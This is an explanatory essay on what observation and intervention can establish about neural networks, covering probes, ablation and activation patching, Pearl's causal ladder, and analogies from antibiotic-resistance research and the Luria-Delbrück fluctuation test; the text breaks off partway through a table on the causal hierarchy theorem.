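# What observation and intervention can establish about neural networks and their training

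## The difference between observing a network and intervening on it

Neural networks are the kind of program behind chatbots, image classifiers and most other current AI. Their inner workings form during training instead of being written by hand, so people have to find out afterwards what formed. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies this, gather evidence in two ways. They collect observational evidence by recording what happens inside a network, or over the course of its training, without disturbing anything. They also intervene, deliberately changing one part of the network, its input or its training to see what else changes. A component can look important in the recordings even though changing it has no effect.

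### Networks and how they form

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by weights, adds the products, applies a simple fixed function and passes on the result. An activation is what a part of the network computes for a given input, either a single number or a vector. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay the same.

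Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a large open model, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The transformer keeps a vector for each token, and every layer updates that vector. Components called attention heads move information between positions in the text. The model uses the last layer's vector to compute a probability for every possible next token.

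Training starts from random weights. The model receives a stretch of real text and assigns probabilities to the next token. Its loss, a measure of error, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct token, so the loss grows as that probability shrinks. In *How a model got its weights*, Trott gives the example "I like my coffee with cream and". If the next token is "sugar", a model that gave it a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and a model that gave it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Gradient descent then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. A training run repeats this step many thousands of times on fresh text. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that people therefore "specify how models learn, but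 not what they learn".

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment of training. Pythia, a family of open language models, comes with many checkpoints, and *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 of them: steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, then 1,000, 3,000, 13,000 and every 10,000 steps until 143,000. If two changes happen between steps 3,000 and 13,000, this series cannot show which came first. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), which studies the order in which skills appear, sampled about 20 checkpoints per model from three open families. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher who studies training, said in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) that companies rarely share intermediate checkpoints, and that access to more than one training run of a large model is rarer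 still.

Multiple training runs matter because training involves chance. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. The same training procedure with a different seed produces a different network, which sometimes handles unfamiliar inputs differently.

### Reading activations and replacing them

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off a model's activations, such as whether the model is about to refuse a request. If the probe succeeds, the information can be decoded from the activations, but Barez and colleagues stress that the rest of the network may not use it. The logit lens is another way to read activations. It takes the model's final step, which turns a vector into scores for tokens, and applies it to a vector from an earlier layer. In one example from Lincroft and colleagues, the prompt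 is about the Eiffel Tower, and applying the logit lens to the layer 20 vector at "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third.

In ablation, a researcher removes a component's contribution and measures how much worse the network performs. The researcher can set the component's activation to zero, set it to its average over many inputs, or replace it with its value on an unrelated input. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes all three methods, which can give different results.

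Activation patching is more surgical. It replaces an activation with the one that the same network computed on another input, and records how the output changes. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with three runs:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save the activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but at one layer and one position paste in the saved activation from the Eiffel Tower run.

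If the answer changes to "Paris", the pasted activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. If the answer remains "Rome", the difference must travel by another route. The researcher has to choose two inputs, a site and a measure of success. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the inputs should differ in the relevant information and in as little else as possible.

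Patching can also test a specific idea about what an activation stands for. The Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a small network that adds three numbers. Suppose we think one of its units holds the sum of the first two. If we're right, the unit should hold 4 on the input 1, 3, 5, where the network outputs 9, and it should hold 9 on the input 4, 5, 6. Replacing the unit's activation in the first run with its activation from the second should then change the output to 9 + 5 = 14. Any other output would count against the idea, while 14 would support it only for this pair of inputs.

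All of these are test-time interventions, which act on a trained model while it runs and do not change how it was trained. A training-time intervention alters the training process. Training then continues, and researchers compare the result with an unaltered run. In one version, which Barez and colleagues call a forked-run experiment, two or more runs continue from the same checkpoint and differ in a single factor. Such experiments take far more compute than a patch. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), by Angelica Chen, Saphra and others, describes them as rare.

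### Pearl's three kinds of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels, often pictured as the rungs of a ladder. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) gives each level its own notation.

- Association asks what seeing one thing tells us about another, as when a symptom points to a disease. Its form is P(y|x), the probability of y among the cases in which x happened to occur.
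- Intervention asks what would happen if we did something: if I take aspirin, will my headache go? Its form is P(y|do(x)), the probability of y when someone sets x.
- A counterfactual asks about a case that has already run its course. I took the aspirin and the headache went; would it have gone anyway? Its form is P(y<sub>x</sub>|x′, y′), the probability that y would have followed from x, given that x′ and y′ are what actually happened.

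*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines "do" as replacing whatever normally determines a variable with a constant and leaving every other mechanism unchanged. In one of its examples, if the sum of two dice is 2, both dice show 1, so the difference between them is 0. But if someone announces a sum of 2 regardless of what the dice show, the chance that the difference is 0 is still one in six.

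In their invented medical example, 74% of patients who take a certain drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. Yet if a health official gave the drug to everyone, 25% would survive, and if the official withheld it from everyone, 40% would. The drug lowers survival on average, but taking it is associated with higher survival because doctors prescribe it mainly for a symptom that, in this population, appears only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. Resistance is a confounder, a common cause of two things that makes them vary together whether or not either affects the other.

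A probe estimates something like P(y|h), the probability of output y on inputs where activation h takes a given value. Ablation and patching estimate P(y|do(h)), because they overwrite the activation that the earlier layers computed and then run the later layers on the new value. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal language in interpretability, distinguishes three kinds of claim about a model that refuses harmful requests. If an activation predicts refusal, then refusal is decodable at that layer, but this doesn't show where the model computes it. If changing the activation changes how often the model refuses, then the activation has an effect under the conditions tested. Asking which change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it complied with is a counterfactual question.

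Papers often blur these levels. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their methods support. That count depends on how readers interpret verbs like "encodes", so it reflects loose wording at least as much as wrong results.

### Two networks with the same records

In a set of photographs, two input cues might be snow on the ground (S) and fur on the animal (F). If each cue is present in half the photographs and the two agree in 90% of them, then both are present in 45%, both are absent in 45%, and each appears alone in 5%.

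In network 1, a unit h copies S and the output y copies F, with no connection from h to y. Still, P(y=1|h=1) = 0.45/0.50 = 0.9, and using h to predict the output would give the right answer nine times in ten. If we force h to 1 on every picture, whether or not it shows snow, the output still copies F, which is on half the time, so P(y=1|do(h=1)) = 0.5.

In network 2, h again copies S, but the output follows h unless another input flips the output. That input is present in one picture out of ten and is unrelated to S. P(y=1|h=1) is again 0.9. This time, forcing h to 1 turns the output on in nine pictures out of ten, so P(y=1|do(h=1)) is also 0.9.

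| Quantity | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| h and y both on | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| h and y both off | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| h on, y off | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| h off, y on | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| y on when someone forces h on | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| y on when someone forces h off | 0.5 | 0.1 |

A longer recording does not help distinguish the two networks. Suppose a researcher records h and y on a large number of independently drawn pictures and finds that they agree on *a* of them and disagree on *b*. Each agreement has probability 0.45 in either network, and each disagreement 0.05. The recording therefore has probability 0.45<sup>a</sup> × 0.05<sup>b</sup> in both networks, whatever *a* and *b* are, so a researcher who began at even odds between them is still at even odds after a million pictures. A few dozen pictures with h forced off would nearly always show which network it is, since the output would come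 on about half the time in network 1 and about one time in ten in network 2. Pearl states the general rule that passive observation alone cannot yield an interventional quantity, however much data there is, and Bareinboim and colleagues prove a version of it.

In network 1, the confounder is whatever in the world causes snow and fur to appear in the same photographs. In a deep network, the confounder may be inside the model. Joshi and colleagues point out that an activation in a middle layer can predict refusal because an earlier layer encodes a different concept that causes both the activation and the refusal.

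The word "alone" in the rule matters because a researcher who also records the right third variable can learn more. If F is recorded too, the researcher can calculate the effect of h in network 1 using Pearl's formula for this situation. Among the pictures with h on, the researcher finds how often y is on for each value of F, then averages these rates, weighting each by how common that value of F is among all the pictures.

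P(y=1|do(h=1)) = P(y=1|h=1, F=1) × P(F=1) + P(y=1|h=1, F=0) × P(F=0) = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5

This gives the right answer without intervening on the network, but it depends on two conditions. First, there must be pictures in which h and F differ. If snow and fur had always appeared together, there would be no cases from which to calculate the second term. Second, F must account for any association between h and y that is not an effect of h. We cannot check this assumption about the network from these recordings. In causal inference, the effect of h is said to be not identifiable from h and y alone, meaning that the evidence and the stated assumptions do not determine its value. It becomes identifiable when we add F and the assumption about it.

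Intervening on a network is useful even though a network, unlike a patient, has wiring that is open to inspection. Anyone who looked inside network 1 would see that no connection leads from h to the output. The Stanford AI Lab acknowledges that networks in general are closed, deterministic systems in which every causal relation between the parts is available. But walking through the arithmetic does not answer the questions that people have about a model, such as whether it is safe to deploy. In a transformer of any size, most activations have some path to the output, but the wiring alone does not show how much of a given behaviour depends on that path. The direct way to measure this is to run the model with the activation changed.

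The same toy example shows what the third level, counterfactuals, adds. Suppose network 2 has processed a picture, and h and y were both off. The flipping input must have been absent, so if h had been on, y would certainly have been on. The intervention gave 0.9 because it averages over pictures with and without the flip, whereas the counterfactual concerns this one picture, in which we know the flip was absent. A doctor can never check a counterfactual, since a patient who took aspirin can't go back and not take it, but a network can process the same picture twice. Even so, Joshi and colleagues place patching on the second level, where results are typically averages over many prompts, and consider it an open question when a patch in a transformer gives the true counterfactual.

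### Saphra's grid of evidence

Pearl's levels don't account for when the researcher looks at a network, which matters a great deal. A trained model is the end of a process, and *Position*, a paper on the science of training by Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), describes it as one of many "snapshots of time-evolving processes". Saphra's *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* considers Pearl's levels and timing together.

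The egg belongs to the tawny-flanked prinia, an African bird whose eggs carry markings unique to each female. European naturalists inferred from looking at the eggs that the markings were camouflage, but one of them, Charles Swynnerton, proposed that they help the bird tell its own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in other birds' nests. His idea gained support from comparisons between species and between continents where such parasites have been present for different lengths of time. It was also supported by birds that spread to islands without parasites and lost their intricate markings over generations.

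Saphra sorts evidence about networks in the same way. Observational evidence, in this scheme, means noting that a model has some structure and also some ability. Correlational evidence uses natural variation in a population of models, and causal evidence comes from an intervention. A researcher can collect each of them from finished models or across development. The running example is a set of attention heads that link words by grammatical relation, a verb to its subject for instance, in models that learn to fill in blanked-out words. For the question of whether these heads matter for grammar, the six cells look like this:

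| Evidence | Finished model | Development |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | Look inside a trained model and find both the heads and good grammar | Follow the heads and the grammar scores from checkpoint to checkpoint |
| Correlational | Train many models that differ only in seed, and see whether those with more of the structure have better grammar | Compare many seeds at every checkpoint, and see whether runs that form the structure early also improve early |
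| Causal | Remove the heads from a trained model and measure the damage | Suppress or promote the structure during training and compare with an unaltered run |

Saphra lists a study of these heads for every cell except the correlational one under development. Work on random seeds comes close to filling that cell. Trott compared Pythia models with different random starting points, checkpoint by checkpoint, to see when their preferences between two phrasings of a sentence converge and when they diverge. Biderman and colleagues cite a project that belongs in the correlational cell under finished models. It trained hundreds of small models and related their attention patterns to their behavior on unfamiliar inputs.

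The rows for observational and correlational studies both belong to Pearl's level of association, because in either case researchers do not set the structure they are studying. Comparing runs across seeds is still better than observation alone, because the data and architecture are the same in every run and so cannot explain why structure and ability vary together. The seed could explain it, since changing the seed changes the whole network at once.

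The two causal cells both involve intervention, but on different things. Removing heads from a finished model shows what that set of weights depends on. Suppressing the structure during training shows what the model becomes without it, after all the other weights have had time to adjust. The results can differ, so, as Barez and colleagues point out, damage from an ablation at the end of training does not show that the ability developed because the component formed. Some experiments fall between the cells. Trott and a co-author identified heads that seemed to help small models distinguish the senses of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", and ablated them at every checkpoint. This had no effect early in training, because the models could not yet do the task, but it hurt performance later. The experiment repeated a test-time intervention at many points in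 training without changing the training itself.

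## What research on antibiotic resistance shows about observation and experiment

Saphra has also used antibiotic resistance to explain when researchers need to intervene. In the 2023 essay *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient, Saphra urged researchers to study how networks develop, but added that watching them train cannot settle every question about causes. Saphra wrote that biologists who study resistance deliberately expose bacteria to antibiotics "rather than waiting and hoping to find a natural ...". A natural experiment is a change not made for research, such as a new law, that lets researchers compare outcomes with and without some factor.

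Researchers routinely expose bacteria to antibiotics to study resistance, but these experiments do not show whether resistance would fall across a country if farmers or doctors used fewer antibiotics. On their own, they also do not show whether the resistant bacteria were present before the exposure.

### Comparing countries

Bacteria are resistant to an antibiotic if they survive doses that would normally kill them or stop their growth. If antibiotic use favours such bacteria, countries that use more antibiotics should have more resistance. *Outpatient antibiotic use in Europe and association with resistance* (2005) compared 26 countries. Outpatient use ranged from 10.0 daily doses per 1,000 inhabitants per day in the Netherlands to 32.2 in France, and resistance was more common where use was higher, mostly in the south and east. *Antibiotic Selection Pressure and Resistance in Streptococcus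 pneumoniae and Streptococcus pyogenes* (Albrich, Monnet and Harbarth, 2004) found a correlation of 0.75 across 20 countries between total antibiotic use and the share of pneumococci, a common cause of pneumonia, that had reduced sensitivity to penicillin. Squaring 0.75 gives 0.56, so a straight line relating resistance to use would account for a little over half of the variation in resistance between countries.

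That strong correlation could arise in several ways. Antibiotic use may increase resistance. Resistance may also increase use, because a patient whose first prescription fails gets a second one. Or poor sanitation might cause more infections, and so more prescriptions, while also helping resistant strains spread.

Collignon, Athukorala and colleagues (2015), in *Antimicrobial Resistance*, accounted for such background conditions in 28 European countries between 1998 and 2010, and attributed a major part of the differences in resistance to poor governance and corruption. When Collignon and Beggs (2019), in *Socioeconomic Enablers for Contagion*, grouped countries into regions, the correlation between antibiotic use and resistance changed from positive to negative, while poor infrastructure and corruption were associated with more resistance. They do not conclude that antibiotics prevent resistance,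 but think that contagion, the spread of resistant bacteria and their genes, is a major cause that researchers have neglected.

The answer also depends on which bacteria researchers count. *Population-Level Uncoupling of Antimicrobial Usage and Resistance*, a 2026 study of *E. coli* bloodstream infections, concluded that the volume of antibiotics used is not enough to explain resistance in serious infections. It cites an international study of gut bacteria in which higher national use was associated with more resistance genes in harmless species, but much less consistently in those that cause disease. Comparisons like these can show that use and resistance are correlated in some places and some bacteria, but not how far resistance would fall if France prescribed as little as the Netherlands.

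### Denmark's ban on avoparcin

Farmers used to add the antibiotic avoparcin to animal feed to make the animals grow faster. Avoparcin is a close chemical relative of vancomycin, which in the mid-1990s was one of the few drugs that still worked against some hospital infections. Hammerum, Heuer and colleagues (2007) trace concern about avoparcin to a 1993 report of vancomycin-resistant enterococci, a type of gut bacteria, outside hospitals in the United Kingdom (*Danish Integrated Antimicrobial Resistance Monitoring and Research Program*). The finding was surprising because farm animals had not been treated with vancomycin, and avoparcin became the suspected cause. Denmark banned it in May 1995 and set up a national monitoring programme that September.

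Bager, Aarestrup and colleagues report in *Glycopeptide resistance in Enterococcus faecium from broilers and pigs* that the resistant share of *Enterococcus faecium* in broilers, which are chickens raised for meat, fell substantially between the end of 1995 and the first half of 1998. By 2005 it was below 3%. In a before-and-after comparison like this, something else may have changed at the same time. But an overall decline in antibiotic use on farms could not explain the early drop, since Denmark's total use of growth promoters kept rising until 1998.

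In pigs, the ban at first seemed to make no difference. Hammerum and colleagues attribute this to tylosin, an antibiotic from the macrolide family that farmers were still giving pigs. Nearly all the resistant enterococci from Danish pigs belonged to a single clone, meaning that they descended from one ancestor. In this clone, the gene for vancomycin resistance sat on the same mobile piece of DNA as a gene for macrolide resistance, so using tylosin also favoured vancomycin resistance.

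If that was right, resistance in pigs should fall once farmers used less tylosin. Tylosin use for growth promotion dropped sharply in 1998, and the resistant share in pigs fell significantly in 1999 and 2000. This is good evidence, but it is less well controlled than a laboratory test, because in 1998 Danish producers stopped giving any growth promoter to pigs in the last stage of fattening and so withdrew other drugs along with tylosin.

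Other researchers still found resistant enterococci long after the bans. *Relations between the consumption of antimicrobial growth promoters and the occurrence* reports them on 99% of the Norwegian farms that had once used avoparcin, three years after Norway banned it. *Benefits and risks of antimicrobial use in food-producing animals* mentions a survey that found them in 47% of broiler faeces samples 15 years after the European ban. These surveys used more sensitive methods than the Danish programme, which collected enterococci without selecting for resistance and then measured what share was resistant. The survey that found 47% used selective enrichment, which lets resistant bacteria multiply before testing, so it can detect even a few. Both sets of results can be true, because the resistant bacteria became rare but did not disappear.

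The ban showed what happened over ten years when a whole country's farmers gave up a drug while all the other drugs on the farms still acted on the same bacteria. A laboratory could not have produced this evidence. The failure in pigs was also informative, because it led to an explanation that researchers could test against later events.

### A randomized trial in healthy volunteers

In a trial published in 2007, Surbhi Malhotra-Kumar and colleagues studied what happens in individual people who take an antibiotic, which neither the country comparisons nor the Danish data show. They randomly assigned 224 healthy volunteers to three days of azithromycin, seven days of clarithromycin (both macrolides), or a placebo. They then measured what share of the streptococci living harmlessly in the volunteers' throats was resistant to macrolides. Because assignment was random, the people who got the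 drugs did not differ systematically from the others in illness, habits or earlier prescriptions.

NEJM Clinician reported that the resistant share rose during treatment from 26% to 86% with azithromycin and from 30% to 82% with clarithromycin. The placebo group had no such rise. According to MDedge's *Use of Antibiotics Drives Resistance, Study Shows*, resistance was still higher in both treated groups after six months. This later result is less certain because 105 of the volunteers had dropped out by then.

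This is direct evidence that taking a macrolide increases the resistant share of a person's throat bacteria. The researchers also called macrolide use "the single most important driver" of macrolide resistance in people. The trial can't support that ranking, because it varied only drug use. It did not measure how much resistance spreads from person to person, which Collignon and Beggs consider so important.

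The trial also does not show where the resistant bacteria came from. More than a quarter of the streptococci were resistant before treatment, so the drugs may only have killed the sensitive ones and left more room for the rest.

### Luria and Delbrück's fluctuation test

Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, found a way to tell whether exposure makes some bacteria resistant or only reveals those that already were. They exposed the bacterium *E. coli* to a virus instead of an antibiotic, but the problem is the same. When the virus attacks a large culture, it kills nearly all the bacteria, but a few survive, and their descendants are resistant too.

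Under the mutation hypothesis, a bacterium occasionally becomes resistant by chance while the culture is growing, with no virus present, and passes the resistance on. Under the acquired immunity hypothesis, no bacterium is resistant beforehand, but each has a small chance of surviving its encounter with the virus, and survivors become resistant and pass the resistance on. Exposing the bacteria to the virus and looking at the survivors was the only way to detect resistance at the time, but this doesn't distinguish between the hypotheses, since both predict a few survivors with resistant offspring.

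The fluctuation test has five steps:

1. Start many separate cultures, each from a few hundred bacteria at most, so that a resistant one is unlikely to be among them.
2. Let each culture grow to hundreds of millions of bacteria or more, without any virus.
3. Spread all or part of each culture on a plate covered with the virus.
4. Count the colonies that grow. Each comes from a bacterium that survived.
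5. Compare the mean of these counts with their variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean.

If bacteria acquire immunity on contact, every bacterium in every culture has the same small chance of survival, whether or not its relatives survive. The number of survivors per culture should then follow a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. If the mean is m, the probability of exactly k survivors is e<sup>−m</sup>m<sup>k</sup>/k!, and the variance is also m.

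If resistance comes from earlier mutations, the survivors come in families. A mutation in the last generation leaves a single resistant bacterium, but a mutation ten generations earlier leaves about a thousand. Suppose the culture ends with N bacteria, and in each generation a small fraction *a* of the bacteria are new mutants. At g generations before the end there were N/2<sup>g</sup> bacteria, which means aN/2<sup>g</sup> new mutants on average, and each of these has 2<sup>g</sup> descendants by the end. This generation therefore adds the following amounts to the final count of resistant bacteria:

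- to the mean: aN/2<sup>g</sup> × 2<sup>g</sup> = aN
- to the variance: aN/2<sup>g</sup> × (2<sup>g</sup>)<sup>2</sup> = aN × 2<sup>g</sup>

Mutations in each generation add the same amount to the mean number of survivors, but those in earlier generations add more to the variance. Early mutations are rare, so most cultures have none and end up with few survivors, while an occasional culture has a very large number. In his introduction to a reprint of Luria and Delbrück's paper, Robert Robbins quotes Luria recalling that the idea came to him at a faculty dance, when a colleague who had been losing at a slot machine hit the jackpot.

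Luria and Delbrück first had to check that the plating itself did not cause large differences, so they plated several samples from the same culture. Then they plated separate cultures. These are some of their results, with the variance for separate cultures corrected for sampling error:

| What they plated | Mean number of colonies | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 samples from one culture | 16.7 | 15 |
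| 10 samples from another single culture | 51.4 | 27 |
| 8 separate cultures | 23.8 | 84 |
| 20 separate cultures | 11.35 | 694 |
| 12 separate cultures | 30 | 6,620 |

The counts for the 20 cultures were 1, 0, 3, 0, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, 6, 107, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 64, 0 and 35. In a Poisson distribution with the same mean, 11.35, a count of zero has a probability of about 1 in 85,000, but 11 of the 20 cultures had a count of zero.

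The same reasoning gives the mutation rate. In one experiment, 29 of 87 cultures contained no resistant bacteria. The number of mutations per culture, unlike the number of resistant bacteria, should follow a Poisson distribution. If m is the mean number of mutations per culture, then e<sup>−m</sup> = 29/87, so m is 1.10. Each culture held 240 million bacteria, so there was about one mutation for every 220 million bacteria. *Criticality in the Luria-Delbrück model with an arbitrary mutation rate* (2024) notes that researchers have since used the method to measure how often mutations for antibiotic resistance occur.

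The result rules out that all the resistance arose on contact with the virus, at least if conditions were the same in every culture, but not that some of it did. If a few bacteria in each culture had acquired resistance on contact, in addition to the mutants already there, the variance would still have been far above the mean. *Luria-Delbruck, revisited* (2017) argues that the classic experiment does not exclude Lamarckian evolution, in which organisms pass on characteristics acquired during their lives. Luria and Delbrück considered their results proof that the resistance came from a heritable change independent of the virus. In nearly every experiment, though, the counts varied even more than their theory predicted, perhaps because early mutations were more common than they had assumed.

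Applying the virus was an intervention, but every culture received the same treatment, so there were no different treatments to compare. The evidence came from comparing the chance variation between repeats of the same experiment with the amount of variation calculated from each hypothesis. In Saphra's grid, this would count as correlational evidence.

### Building 32 versions of a resistance gene

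Resistance often takes several mutations, and their order may matter. Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006), in *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, studied the gene for an enzyme that lets bacteria break down penicillin and related drugs. Five mutations in this gene together make bacteria highly resistant to one such drug, cefotaxime, raising the dose needed to stop their growth from 0.088 to about 4,100 micrograms per millilitre. Since each mutation can be present or absent, the gene has 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 possible versions. The researchers built all of them, put them into bacteria and measured the resistance.

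The effect of a mutation often depended on which others were present. Here are the results for two of the five, known as M182T and G238S:

| Mutations present | Cefotaxime needed to stop growth (micrograms per millilitre) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.088 |
| M182T only | 0.063 |
| G238S only | 1.4 |
| Both | 32 |

M182T makes no statistically significant difference to resistance on its own, but increases it more than twentyfold when G238S is already present. G238S makes the enzyme better at destroying cefotaxime but also less stable and more likely to clump, and M182T counteracts both side effects.

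Five mutations can occur in 5! = 120 orders. Weinreich and colleagues assumed that a mutation spreads through a population only if it increases resistance when it occurs. 102 of the orders are then impossible, because at least one step in each fails to increase resistance. Of the remaining 18, two to four would account for half of all cases, depending on how strongly selection favours larger improvements. These counts leave out other mutations, other drugs and the transfer of genes between bacteria. More orders would be possible if mutations that don't affect resistance could also spread.

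*Initial Mutations Direct Alternative Pathways of Protein Evolution* reports an experiment that evolved the same enzyme towards cefotaxime resistance in several separate lines. Most lines acquired the same three mutations in the same order, as the idea of restricted paths would predict, but a few followed different paths.

A researcher who tested M182T only in the original gene would have concluded that it had nothing to do with resistance. Ablation has the same weakness, because removing one component from a network shows its effect only with all the others in place. Weinreich and colleagues could test every combination of mutations because there were just 32. A model with 100 attention heads has 2<sup>100</sup> combinations of kept and removed heads, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, which is too many to test.

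### The markings on the prinia's eggs

Because nobody can rerun the evolution of a bird, the evidence about the prinia's eggs had to come mostly from comparisons. It was still enough to make the first explanation, camouflage, look wrong. Camouflage doesn't easily explain why the markings differ from one female to another, but they would have to differ if they were signatures that help each female spot a cuckoo finch's egg.

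Comparisons between species and between continents support the same conclusion. The parasites' preferred hosts have more individually distinctive markings than other nesting birds, and markings are more elaborate in Africa and Australia, where parasites have the longer history, than in Europe. Saphra compares the continents to checkpoints from different stages of one process, with North America as the stage before any parasites that depend entirely on other birds' nests. This is wrong about North America, which has cowbirds. The continents also have different birds, climates and predators, so they are not stages of a single history.

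The loss of markings on islands without parasites is a natural experiment. It happened in a species other than the prinia, and such an island may also have fewer of the predators that camouflage would guard against. Even so, the change came after the parasites were gone, an order of events that the comparison of continents can't show. Saphra classes the island case as causal evidence, which gives natural experiments more credit than the remark about antibiotics does. A later section covers their equivalents in model training.

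### How far the comparison applies to neural networks

Parallel cultures are a lot like training runs with different seeds. In both cases, researchers repeat a process under the same conditions, chance produces different outcomes, and an early accident can have large effects later. But Luria and Delbrück could learn from the variation because each of their hypotheses predicted how much there should be. If two explanations of a network's behaviour make no such predictions, finding that seeds differ a lot won't help researchers choose between them.

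In other ways networks are much easier to study. Luria and Delbrück needed an indirect test because they could detect resistance only by applying the virus. A researcher can examine a checkpoint without changing it, then continue training from the same weights. To find out whether a structure formed before or after the model saw a certain kind of text, the researcher can look at checkpoints saved before that text arrived. A training run restarted with the same seed and data will also repeat exactly if the hardware and software do the arithmetic in the same way, whereas a culture of bacteria never has the same mutations twice. Researchers can inspect every activation too, but as the snow and fur networks showed, seeing all the values of a unit and an output does not reveal whether one affects the other.

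The comparison is weakest in how change happens. The Gradient essay grants that training is "not literally biological evolution". Bacteria evolve as large populations in which individuals compete, and the fluctuation test indicates that mutations for resistance arise without the virus that makes them useful. Ordinary training changes a single set of weights, with no competitors. Gradient descent calculates each change from the model's errors on the current text, so the data cause the changes that help to predict them. In this respect training is more like acquired immunity, the hypothesis that Luria and Delbrück argued against, than like mutation and selection. Training also adjusts all the weights at once, rather than one mutation at a time, so a count like 18 possible orders out of 120 has no direct equivalent. Biology is a good source of ideas about what might happen in a network, for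 example that some structures are vestigial, left over from an earlier stage and hardly needed any more, but only experiments on networks can establish whether a particular attention head is vestigial.

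## The view that a causal claim needs an intervention

Many philosophers and interpretability researchers hold that calling one thing a cause of another is a claim about how changing the first would affect the second. If they are right, recordings of a network can suggest causes, but confirming them requires either making the change or assuming something the recordings do not show.

### Causes as handles

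A barometer usually falls before a storm because low air pressure causes both, so pushing the needle down won't start a storm. In 1993 the philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes two problems with this proposal. A free agent might set the needle to match the air pressure, so the needle would still predict the storm without causing it. Patients might also recover after an experimenter gives them a useless drug, because of a placebo effect.

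The philosopher James Woodward's account avoids these problems by specifying what sort of change counts. X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, and an intervention has to meet four conditions:

1. It alone fixes the value of X, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes.
2. It does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X.
3. It does not itself result from something that affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
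4. It leaves Y's other causes as they were, except for any that lie between X and Y.

The placebo effect breaks the second condition, and the agent who checks the air pressure breaks the third.

Critics object that Woodward's account is circular, because its conditions for an intervention mention causes. Woodward accepts that the account does not reduce causation to anything simpler. But an experimenter can test whether X causes Y without already knowing the answer, because the test requires knowing only how the intervention relates to X, to Y and to Y's other causes.

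Another objection is that there are many causes that people cannot manipulate. The moon's gravity causes the tides, but nobody can adjust it. Woodward replies that a causal claim is about what would happen under an intervention, which we can work out from physics even if no one could carry the intervention out. The conditions for an intervention also don't mention people, so a natural process that meets them counts as one. On this view, the loss of egg markings on islands without parasites could be causal evidence, provided that nothing else about the islands affected the markings.

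An intervention can also fail to reveal a real cause. Suppose one group of genes produces a trait, and a second group takes over whenever the first is inactive. Switching off the first group leaves the trait unchanged. A geneticist can find the first group's effect by keeping the second switched off while varying the first. Similarly, a component may be a cause of a network's behaviour even if ablating it does no damage, because the account requires only that some intervention on the component would change the behaviour in some circumstances.

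### Applying the account to networks

In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner apply Woodward's account to language models. They compare a probe to an instrument that reads ripples on a pond. If you threw block letters spelling a word into the water, a good enough instrument might decode the word from the ripples they left, but this would not show that the pond represents the word.

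On this view, an activation pattern represents something only if it carries information about that thing, it influences the model's behaviour in a way that matters for the task, and the model can get it wrong. A successful probe is evidence only for the first condition. To test the second, a researcher has to change the pattern and see whether the behaviour changes as expected. The third would be met if, for example, a pattern that usually marks harmful requests also appeared on a harmless one and the model then refused it.

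An ablation meets Woodward's conditions better than most experiments on people or animals do. Setting an activation to zero overrides everything that normally determines it and changes the output only through that activation. The conditions are harder to meet when X is a concept, such as whether the model treats a request as harmful. A researcher who edits an activation vector to change X may also change information in the vector about the request's topic or tone, which could affect the answer by another route.

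### The causal hierarchy theorem

Woodward's account is about what causal claims mean. It doesn't imply that only an intervention can support one, because we might be able to work out from records what an intervention would do. Bareinboim and colleagues proved a limit on this, the causal hierarchy theorem.

The theorem applies to structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of other variables and of unobserved background factors. For almost every such model, knowing all the answers at one of Pearl's three levels is not enough to answer every question at a higher level. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

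For any causal model, another assigns the same probability to every combination of recorded values but gives a different answer to some question about interventions. If the recorded variables vary together, one can construct a second model in which a single hidden factor sets them all. This model would produce the same records, but forcing one variable to a new value in it would never change another.

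If the variables do not vary together, one may still affect another. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with a treatment and recovery, which amounts to four equally common types of patient:

| Type of patient | Takes the drug | Recovers | Would recover on the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | No | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes |

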